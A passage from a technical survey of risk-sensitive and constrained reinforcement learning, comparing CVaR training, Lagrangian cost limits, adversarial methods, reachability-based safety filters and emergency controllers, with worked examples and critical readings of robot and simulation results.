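Zeng and Dixit trained their robot in simulation on flat ground, with noisy sensors and varying joint strength. They used PPO and CVaR training at five levels of α, with ten random seeds for each, and compared the resulting policies in eight altered simulations. The most cautious policies did best with drifting velocity readings, delayed commands, rough ground and random pushes. With drifting readings or delayed commands, the policy for α = 0.05 earned nearly twice PPO's return, on average and in the tail. The policy for α = 0.25 was best with altered friction and outdated observations, and PPO was best with altered joint strength and on a slope. Zeng and Dixit claim in their abstract nearly double the performance in unseen environments, but their detailed results support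 this in only two of the eight simulations.

The researchers then tested three of the policies on a real Unitree Go2 robot. The grass was artificial turf with soft cones hidden underneath.

| Terrain | Success, α = 0.05 | Success, α = 0.25 | Success, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ramp | 55% | 70% | 30% |
| Grass | 85% | 60% | 55% |

Both cautious policies beat PPO on the ramp, but the more cautious one failed to climb it in 30% of attempts. At full speed it sometimes stopped moving despite the command to walk. On flat ground, where nothing went wrong, it earned about a fifth less reward per second than PPO. Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials per policy on each terrain, but success rates of 55% and 70% are impossible with 15 trials, so the actual number of trials is unclear. With so few trials, a difference of five percentage points, such as the one between α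 = 0.25 and PPO on grass, means little.

Noorani's results with altered pole lengths also support risk aversion. As the length moved away from 0.5, the risk-neutral agents' average over their worst tenth of episodes fell quickly, while risk-averse agents stayed stable over a wider range. But risk-seeking agents were also somewhat more robust than risk-neutral ones. The game does not explain this, because a risk-seeking agent plans with a helper instead of an opponent. Part of the gain may come from easier training, since Noorani trained the risk-neutral actor-critic for 5,000 episodes to reach performance similar to that of the risk-sensitive versions after 2,000.

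Enders and colleagues tested entropic risk on a grid problem that represents tasks such as inventory control and ride-hailing. Their risk-sensitive agent did better than a risk-neutral one when conditions changed, and just as well under the training conditions. Entropy regularisation, which rewards an agent for randomising its actions, was even more robust to the changes but did worse under the training conditions. In a weighted average of performance under the training and changed conditions, risk sensitivity scored higher than entropy regularisation only if the training conditions had a weight of at least 37%. An operator who cares mostly about performance after a change would choose entropy regularisation.

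*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* tested policies under altered transition probabilities. Within its double-layered risk measure, applying CVaR to uncertainty about the model gave lower costs than averaging over that uncertainty. In most of the 20 training stages, the method also had a lower worst-case cost than ordinary Q-learning or nested CVaR. Nested CVaR also protects against model errors, but an α chosen to reflect aversion to bad luck may not match the size of those errors.

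### Missing harms and the choice of risk level

A risk measure cannot correct a wrong reward. If the designer leaves a kind of harm out of the cost, a policy can have a CVaR of zero and still cause that harm in every episode.

This happened in a mild form when Zeng and Dixit used a bandit algorithm to set the robot's level of caution. The algorithm tries several policies and increasingly favours those with the highest returns. Within about two minutes, it settled on PPO on flat ground and on α = 0.25 on the ramp. On grass it rejected α = 0.05, the policy that most often stayed upright, because that policy earned less reward per second. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that their reward does not account for this risk. The method also has to try each risky policy before it can reject it, which may be unacceptable if one fall destroys the robot.

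A designer can reduce the problem by measuring harm as a separate cost and applying the risk measure to that cost. Training against an opponent that changes the rewards, as policy regularisation implicitly does, also protects against moderate errors in the rewards. But neither method identifies a harm that nobody thought to include.

Somebody also has to choose α or β. In the first bound, α is the share of episodes in which people are willing to accept a cost above $d$. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* gives the example of an aggressive treatment that works best for most patients but seriously harms a few. It suggests letting each patient choose a treatment based on their own view of the risks, since data on outcomes can't settle how much risk a patient should accept.

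Zeng and Dixit argue that any risk level chosen in advance is likely to be wrong, because nobody knows the conditions in which the robot will work. In experiments on navigating around obstacles, *DiffCVaR* (2026) reports fewer collisions when the policy adjusted its risk levels (2.6% of runs) than with a fixed level (7.6%) or without the method's safety layer (19.6%). But once a program adjusts the level to improve performance, the level no longer shows how much harm people have agreed to accept. The operator should therefore set a separate limit on collisions and test the finished policy against it.

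## Safety constraints and forbidden states as games

An operator can set a separate limit on collisions and ask the agent to maximise reward only among the policies that stay within it. This is also a game, but the second player chooses the penalty for harm instead of changing the probabilities of outcomes. If the operator bans certain states, the second player disturbs the agent's motion to try to force it into one of them.

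### A player who sets the price of harm

Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the average reward of policy π, $J_c(\pi)$ its average safety cost and $d$ the limit on that cost. The second player chooses a price $\lambda\ge0$ for each unit of cost above the limit, and the agent receives

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

The second player wants $L$ to be low. If the policy breaks the limit, a high enough price makes $L$ as low as the second player likes. If the policy respects the limit, a positive price would only give the agent a refund, so the best price is zero and the agent keeps $J_r(\pi)$. The agent therefore solves the original problem by choosing the policy that does best against the worst price:

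$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge0}L(\pi,\lambda)=\max\{J_r(\pi): J_c(\pi)\le d\}.$$

Mathematicians call $L$ the Lagrangian and $\lambda$ the Lagrange multiplier.

In the lottery from the first section, the average reward is 7 and the average harm is 2, while the safe action has a reward of 5 and no harm. Suppose the limit on average harm is 1 and the agent plays the lottery with probability $p$. Then

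$$L=5+2p-\lambda(2p-1).$$

The agent always gambles if $\lambda$ is below 1 and never gambles if it is above 1. The second player raises $\lambda$ if $p$ is above one half and lowers it if $p$ is below. The saddle point is $p=1/2$ and $\lambda=1$, with a value of 6. This $\lambda$ is also the rate at which the best average reward increases with the limit $d$, so raising $d$ from 1 to 1.1 raises that reward from 6 to 6.1.

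If the agent can't randomise, it gets 5 when it moves first, because it has to play safe, and 6 when the other player has to set the penalty for harm first. Randomising closes this gap because average reward and average harm are both linear in $p$.

The mixed policy meets the limit only on average, and 5% of its episodes still lose 20. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão et al., 2021) gives a more extreme two-step example in which each move earns a reward of 1 and has a safety cost of 1, and the limit is 1.95. An agent that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an average cost of 1.8 but exceeds the limit in 81% of episodes.

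### Why the price and the policy oscillate

With $x=p-\tfrac12$ and $y=\lambda-1$, the Lagrangian in the lottery example becomes $6-2xy$, which has the same form as the earlier game in which two learners circled the saddle point or spiralled away from it. While the agent gambles too often, the multiplier $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ passes 1, the agent starts to gamble less, but $\lambda$ keeps rising until $p$ falls below one half. By then $\lambda$ is high enough to push $p$ much lower. The multiplier then falls, and eventually the agent returns to gambling.

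Changing the penalty more slowly does not fix this. If the agent fully adapts to each penalty, it switches between always and never gambling whenever the penalty crosses 1. At any moment its average harm is either 2 or 0, although the average over training is close to 1. A designer who keeps only the last policy may therefore deploy one that does twice the permitted harm. Choosing at random among many saved policies before each episode would bring the average harm to about 1.

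Several of the methods below build on soft actor-critic (SAC), which gives the agent a bonus for randomising. In the lottery example, this bonus makes $p$ respond gradually to the price, and both converge if the learning steps are small. Convergence is not guaranteed with neural networks and noisy estimates.

### An opponent inside the constraint

WCSAC limits the CVaR of the safety cost instead of its average. If $C$ is the total cost of an episode, the game becomes

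$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\lambda\ge0,\;Q}\;\Big\{J_r(\pi)-\lambda\big(\mathbb E_Q[C]-d\big)\Big\},$$

where the usual CVaR opponent chooses $Q$. The price setter now has this opponent as an ally, but the ally can change the odds only inside the constraint. The agent still judges its reward by the model's own probabilities, so harmless variation in reward does not make it cautious.

In the lottery example at α = 0.2, the opponent can multiply the chance of a loss by five. The CVaR of the harm is then $10p$, so a limit of 1 allows the agent to gamble in one episode out of ten. Its average reward falls from 6 to 5.2.

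A smaller α can bring back the saddle-point gap. At α = 0.05, the CVaR of the harm is $40p$ up to $p=0.5$ and stays at 20 above that. The best permitted policy gambles with probability 0.025 and earns 5.05. No Lagrange multiplier leads the agent to this policy, because at every multiplier either always gambling or never gambling does at least as well. The agent switches between the two at a multiplier of 0.1, where $L$ is 5.1. Averaging saved policies no longer helps. If 5% of them gamble, the average of the policies' separate CVaRs is 1, but the mixture has a CVaR of 2, twice the limit.

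Yang and colleagues use a formula in place of a trained opponent. They train one network to estimate the mean of the remaining cost and another to estimate its variance. They assume the cost is Gaussian, so its CVaR is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation (about 1.75 at α = 0.1 and 0.8 at α = 0.5). The Lagrange multiplier on the safety constraint rises when this CVaR estimate, averaged over stored experience, is above the limit.

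The Gaussian assumption is least reliable for rare disasters. If a harm of 20 has a probability of 0.01, its CVaR at α = 0.01 is 20, but the Gaussian formula gives about 5.5. In theory, the CVaR of future harm must also stay below the limit at every step, but updating a single penalty weight from an average weakens this constraint by letting low estimates in some states offset high ones in others.

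The experiments used a simulated robot that moves across a plane to a goal and incurs a cost of 1 for every step in a hazardous area. The cost limit was 15 per episode, and each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps. The table shows 300 test runs on a fixed map, 100 for each of three random seeds. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricts each policy update so that the average cost stays within the limit, and SAC-Lagrangian uses the price game for average cost.

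| Method | Average cost | Average cost in the worst tenth | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| CPO | 16.3 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian meets the limit on average, but almost all of its cost comes from the worst tenth of runs, where the average cost is more than nine times the limit. Only WCSAC at α = 0.1 keeps the average cost of its worst tenth below 15, and it has the lowest return of the six. The other two versions of WCSAC also meet their own limits, but with so much to spare that α alone can't explain their low costs. At α = 0.5, for example, the average cost over the worst half of runs is only 3.6. At α = 0.1, nearly all the cost again comes from at most a tenth of the runs, so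 the distribution of costs is far from Gaussian. The result is encouraging, but it rests on the 30 worst runs and does not show that the formula would work for rarer harms.

### Keeping away from an adversary's behaviour

Flet-Berliac and Basu (2022), in *SAAC*, use an adversary with a policy of its own. It learns from the agent's experience which actions lead to broken constraints, but it never acts in the environment. The agent then earns a bonus for behaving differently. If ν is the adversary's policy, the agent maximises in each state

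$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]+\tau\,H(\pi)+\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu),$$

where $Q$ is the expected reward from taking an action, $H(\pi)$ measures how random the policy is, and τ and κ are weights. The adversary maximises its own estimate of risk, plus a bonus for randomness. The game is not zero-sum, because the adversary doesn't care how much reward the agent earns.

The adversary chooses each action with a probability proportional to an exponential of the action's estimated risk, so the logarithm of that probability equals the risk, up to a scale factor and an additive constant. Penalising the agent for risky actions is therefore equivalent to giving it a bonus for actions that the adversary rarely takes. The risk estimate also includes later harm, so the penalty applies before the agent reaches a state where every action is dangerous.

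This objective does not enforce a limit on harm. The risk estimate assumes the adversary keeps control after the first action, so it does not measure the agent's own risk. The algorithm also adjusts κ to keep the KL divergence near a target. The designer therefore chooses how different the two policies should be rather than how much harm to allow.

Flet-Berliac and Basu tested three adversaries on simulated walking robots with limits on joint angles and speeds. One earns a reward when constraints break, one uses CVaR, and one uses the mean and standard deviation of the return. They trained each agent for a million steps with nine random seeds and counted failures. On the two-legged walker, SAC had about 66 failures, and the three versions of SAAC had 49, 54 and 19. They used the third version for the harder tests on a four-legged robot, against TQC, a distributional algorithm, and a variant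 of TQC that drops the highest return estimates:

| Failures during training | Torso must stay upright | Joints must stay within limits |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 8,444 ± 696 | 12,583 ± 997 |
| TQC | 8,298 ± 698 | 11,739 ± 996 |
| TQC with CVaR | 6,298 ± 1,079 | 9,016 ± 1,011 |
| SAAC, mean and standard deviation | 4,633 ± 657 | 8,069 ± 803 |

SAAC also reached the best returns sooner than SAC. The comparison leaves out methods that enforce a limit, such as SAC-Lagrangian. Thousands of failures would also be unacceptable on a real robot.

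It is also unclear why the third adversary works best. Its formula as printed is the agent's own expected return minus a standard deviation, and maximising this would lead the adversary to high, steady returns instead of danger. The paper estimates the standard deviation from a batch of different states and actions, so the estimate mixes differences between situations with randomness in the outcome. The CVaR adversary has the expected sign in its formula, but its 54 failures are within the spread of SAC's results.

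### Forbidden states as a reachability game

A price for harm cannot express a complete ban. For a ban, control engineers define a margin $g(s)$ that is negative in forbidden states and at least zero elsewhere. The value of a state is the smallest margin on the path that follows, when the agent tries to keep that margin large and an opponent tries to make it small. In each step the agent picks an action $a$, and the opponent sees it and picks a disturbance $w$ from a fixed set. This gives the safety Bellman equation:

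$$V(s)=\min\Big\{g(s),\;\max_a\min_w V(s')\Big\}.$$

This equation keeps only the worst margin, so a good step can't make up for a bad one as it can in an ordinary Bellman equation, which adds up rewards. From any state with $V(s)\ge0$, the agent can avoid the forbidden states forever, whatever the opponent does. The method is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis.

Suppose a vehicle drives towards a wall at 4 metres per step. Braking lowers its speed by 1 before each move, so it needs $3+2+1=6$ metres to stop. The road is slippery, and the opponent can add a metre to each of these moves, for a total of 9. Let $g$ be the distance to the wall, negative beyond it. At 8 metres from the wall, $g$ is 8 but the value is $8-9=-1$, so the vehicle can't be sure of stopping in time.

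Learning algorithms usually need discounting, because repeated updates of the equation above need not converge to a unique solution. According to Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Fisac and colleagues introduced a discounted version in 2019:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,g(s)+\gamma\min\Big\{g(s),\;\max_a\min_w V(s')\Big\}.$$

This version gives extra weight to the current margin, so its errors make states look safer than they are. At γ = 0.9, the vehicle 8 metres from the wall has a value of about 0.51, which wrongly suggests that it is safe. At γ = 0.99, the value is −0.84. A designer therefore has to bring γ close to 1 before trusting the sign of the value.

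### How a safety filter works

Once engineers have computed $V$, they can use it to supervise any other policy. At each step, a safety filter finds the worst value the next state could have under the action that the task policy proposes. If this value is at least zero, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it replaces the action with the one whose worst-case value is highest.

Suppose the vehicle is 10 metres from the wall at a speed of 3, and the task policy chooses to accelerate. The vehicle would move up to 5 metres and then need 9 metres to stop with only 5 left, so the filter makes it brake. If the task policy had chosen to keep the same speed, the filter would have allowed it, because the vehicle would have moved at most 4 metres and then needed 5 of the remaining 6 to stop.

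The task policy can pursue reward freely without causing a violation, as long as $V$ is correct and no disturbance is stronger than the model allows. Rao and colleagues point out that the filter acts only near the boundary, so a task policy that keeps trying to cross the boundary produces jerky motion as the filter switches on and off.

### From the worst disturbance to a budget

The reachability opponent can use the worst disturbance at every step, however unlikely the combination. Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues (2019), in *A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, object that most storms do not cause major floods. They replace this opponent with the budgeted one behind CVaR. Let $G=\max_t\,(-g(s_t))$ be the worst violation during an episode. A state belongs to the risk-sensitive safe set if some policy achieves

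$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)\le r.$$

With $r=0$, the probability of leaving the permitted region is at most α, by the kind of bound derived in the previous section.

In the vehicle example, suppose that each of the three moves slips with probability 0.1, independently of the others. From 8 metres, the vehicle hits the wall only if all three slip, which has probability 0.001. On average it stops 1.7 metres short of the wall. Its average position is 0.42 metres short in the worst 5% of cases and 0.1 metres past the wall in the worst 1%. With $r=0$, the state is therefore safe at α = 0.05 and unsafe at α = 0.01. At α = 0.001, the CVaR opponent can make all three slips certain, as the reachability opponent can.

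Two versions of the analysis compute such sets differently, and only the 2019 version depends on the disputed CVaR recursion. That version replaces the maximum over time with a sum of exponentials, then minimises the CVaR of that sum with the algorithm of Chow and colleagues. Chapman and colleagues only conjectured that the algorithm is correct. In their notes on who did what, they credit Chapman with finding a "minimax error" in the original paper, but do not explain it. Because the recursion can underestimate risk, the computed set may include unsafe states.

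They tested this version on a pond that collects stormwater and overflows at 5 feet. Even when the pond started empty, the CVaR of the overflow was at least 0.25 feet for most risk levels, which suggests that the pond is too small. It was obvious in advance that the best policy was to always keep the valve open. Since the recursion is exact for a fixed policy, the test couldn't reveal the error that arises when the agent has a real choice.

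Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, avoid the recursion. For any policy and any $m\ge1$, they prove that

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)\;\le\;\frac1m\log\Big(\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t e^{-m\,g(s_t)}\Big]\Big).$$

The proof uses three inequalities. First, the largest of several numbers is at most the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, rescaled by $m$. Second, the CVaR of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the CVaR. Third, the CVaR of a non-negative quantity is at most its average divided by α. This leaves an ordinary average of a sum inside the logarithm, which standard planning can minimise. For each value of $m$, the same calculation works for every α.

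Apart from the sum over time, the right-hand side is the expression that EVaR optimises over its risk parameter. The method therefore guards against a stronger opponent than CVaR requires. For the vehicle at α = 0.01, the best bound, with $m$ near 4, is about 0.54 metres past the wall, while the true CVaR is 0.1. The method may reject acceptable states, but it never accepts one that fails the CVaR test. This is the right kind of error for a safety analysis, as long as the model's probabilities are correct.

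An exact calculation is also possible if the state records the worst violation so far, just as the running-return method records past rewards. Chapman and colleagues decided against this because it makes the planning problem larger.

### One value for task and safety

A filter and a task policy that learn separately may keep working against each other. Rao and colleagues train one policy for both purposes. They first estimate the safety value $Q^{\text{safe}}_\pi$ of the agent's current policy with the discounted safety equation. They then use it as a ceiling on the value of the task:

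$$Q(s,a,w)=(1-\gamma)\min\{r,g\}+\gamma\min\Big\{r+\mathbb E\big[\max_{a'}\min_{w'}Q(s',a',w')\big],\;Q^{\text{safe}}_\pi(s,a,w)\Big\}.$$

If the ceiling is high and $r$ is below $g$, this is the usual equation for reward against a worst-case disturbance. An unsafe action has a negative ceiling, and future reward cannot raise the action's value above that ceiling. To stop the ceiling from limiting rewards in safe states, the designer multiplies the margin by a large constant. With rewards of up to 1, γ = 0.99 and a smallest safety value of 0.1, the theory requires a constant of about 1,010.

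The two values depend on each other. A small change in $Q$ can switch the agent to a different action, which can abruptly change its safety value. The algorithm therefore updates the safety value quickly and the joint value slowly. For problems with finitely many states, Rao and colleagues prove that learning converges to the highest return that a policy can achieve while always staying safe.

The proof assumes that learning starts close to a safe solution and that the safety estimate is already negative for every action that could leave the safe set. The second assumption is hard to meet when transitions are random, because the equation averages the values of possible next states. An action with a 90% chance of a margin of 3 and a 10% chance of −1 averages 2.6, so it looks safe.

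The neural version, JointSAC, also trains a disturbance to make the agent fail. Rao and colleagues tested it on 11 simulated robot tasks, with five training seeds and 300 test runs for each. The table gives average reward and safety cost for four tasks.

| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267; 0.03 | 1,170; 0.00 | 1,074; 0.97 | 755; 0.40 |
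| Walker | 2,870; 0.00 | 973; 0.00 | 3,963; 0.25 | 701; 0.27 |
| HalfCheetah with speed limit | 1,783; 0.00 | 986; 0.01 | 2,214; 152.87 | 2,256; 0.15 |
| Walker with speed limit | 1,842; 0.01 | 547; 0.35 | 1,583; 1.56 | 462; 0.76 |

JointSAC's average cost never exceeded 0.03, and it had the highest reward on six of the 11 tasks. JointSAC and the safety filter each had no recorded cost on seven tasks, but the filter usually earned much less reward. The Lagrangian methods varied widely between seeds. On a pole-balancing task, PPO-Lagrangian's results are consistent with complete failure on three of five seeds, and its cost of 153 on HalfCheetah seems to come from a single seed. Oscillating Lagrange multipliers may partly explain this variation, although the experiments did not test this.

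Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's guarantee does not extend to the neural version. They also have to tune the large constant by trial and error, because high values can make training unstable.

### An emergency controller against the worst regular action

*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) splits control between two players. The regular controller minimises the average cost of the task, and the emergency controller tries to keep the system in a safe set. The emergency controller plans for the most dangerous action the regular controller could take, even though causing harm is not the regular controller's objective.

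Safety becomes a problem of exponential utility. Let $k_t$ be the probability that the next state is safe, given the current state and both actions. The probability of staying safe for $n$ steps is

$$\mathbb P[\text{safe for }n\text{ steps}]=\mathbb E^*\Big[\exp\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\log k_t\Big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb E^*$ averages over paths on which every transition leads to a safe state. Over a long time this probability shrinks roughly like $\Lambda^n$, and the emergency controller maximises Λ. If Λ = 0.99, the chance of surviving 100 steps is about 37%. At 0.999 it is about 90%, and only Λ = 1 can rule out a violation in the long run.

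This is formally the risk-seeking form of exponential utility, in which the imagined second player helps the first. The method is cautious because it measures survival and assumes the worst regular action, not because it uses the exponential.

The algorithm, Q-SCC, updates the emergency controller quickly and the regular controller slowly. The regular controller plans as if the system will always stay in the safe set. Lin and colleagues prove that the emergency policy learned in the limit of training always keeps the system in the safe set, provided that every safe state has an emergency action that keeps the next state safe whatever the regular controller does. The guarantee does not cover exploration during training or a policy from training that stops early.

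They tested Q-SCC with 100 random seeds on each of two tasks, a five-by-five grid with three hazardous cells and a simplified car task with 169 safe states. The final policies had a violation probability of exactly zero over 60 decisions and a high probability of reaching the goal. Two Lagrangian-type baselines had frequent violations and reached the goal less often, but the paper shows the baselines' results only in graphs.

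One of the two emergency actions, Shield, blocks every unsafe move by design, which makes the zero violations less impressive. The tests show that the algorithm learns to use a perfect shield when it has one, even though Shield slows the agent on the grid, but not that it can build a shield from imperfect actions. The car task also breaks an assumption of the convergence proof, so its good result is only experimental evidence.

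### Objectives, games and guarantees

The guarantees in the table apply to exact solutions of a correct model.

| Safety objective | Game | Solution concept | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | Agent against a price setter | Saddle point, often with a mixed policy | Average cost is within the limit, but single episodes may exceed it |
| Limit δ on the probability of harm | The same game, with the expected number of unsafe steps as the cost | Saddle point | Probability of harm is at most δ; often stricter than necessary |
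| Limit on CVaR of cost | Agent against a price setter and a CVaR opponent | Agent commits first; a saddle point may not exist | Cost exceeds the limit in at most a fraction α of episodes |
| Distance from unsafe behaviour (SAAC) | Non-zero-sum game with a risk-seeking adversary | Each player's best reply to the other | No limit on harm |
| No forbidden states | Reachability game against any allowed disturbance | Max-min strategies in every state | No violation from states with a value of at least zero |
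| Limit on CVaR of the worst violation | Agent against an opponent with one budget per episode | Agent commits first | Average violation in the worst fraction α is within the limit |
| Highest reward without leaving the safe set | Agent against a disturbance, with a safety ceiling on value | Joint and safety values that are consistent with each other | Best return among always-safe policies, under the conditions of the proof |
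| Survival whatever the regular controller does | Emergency controller against the worst regular action | Max-min policy for long-run survival | No violation if a fully protective emergency action exists in every safe state |
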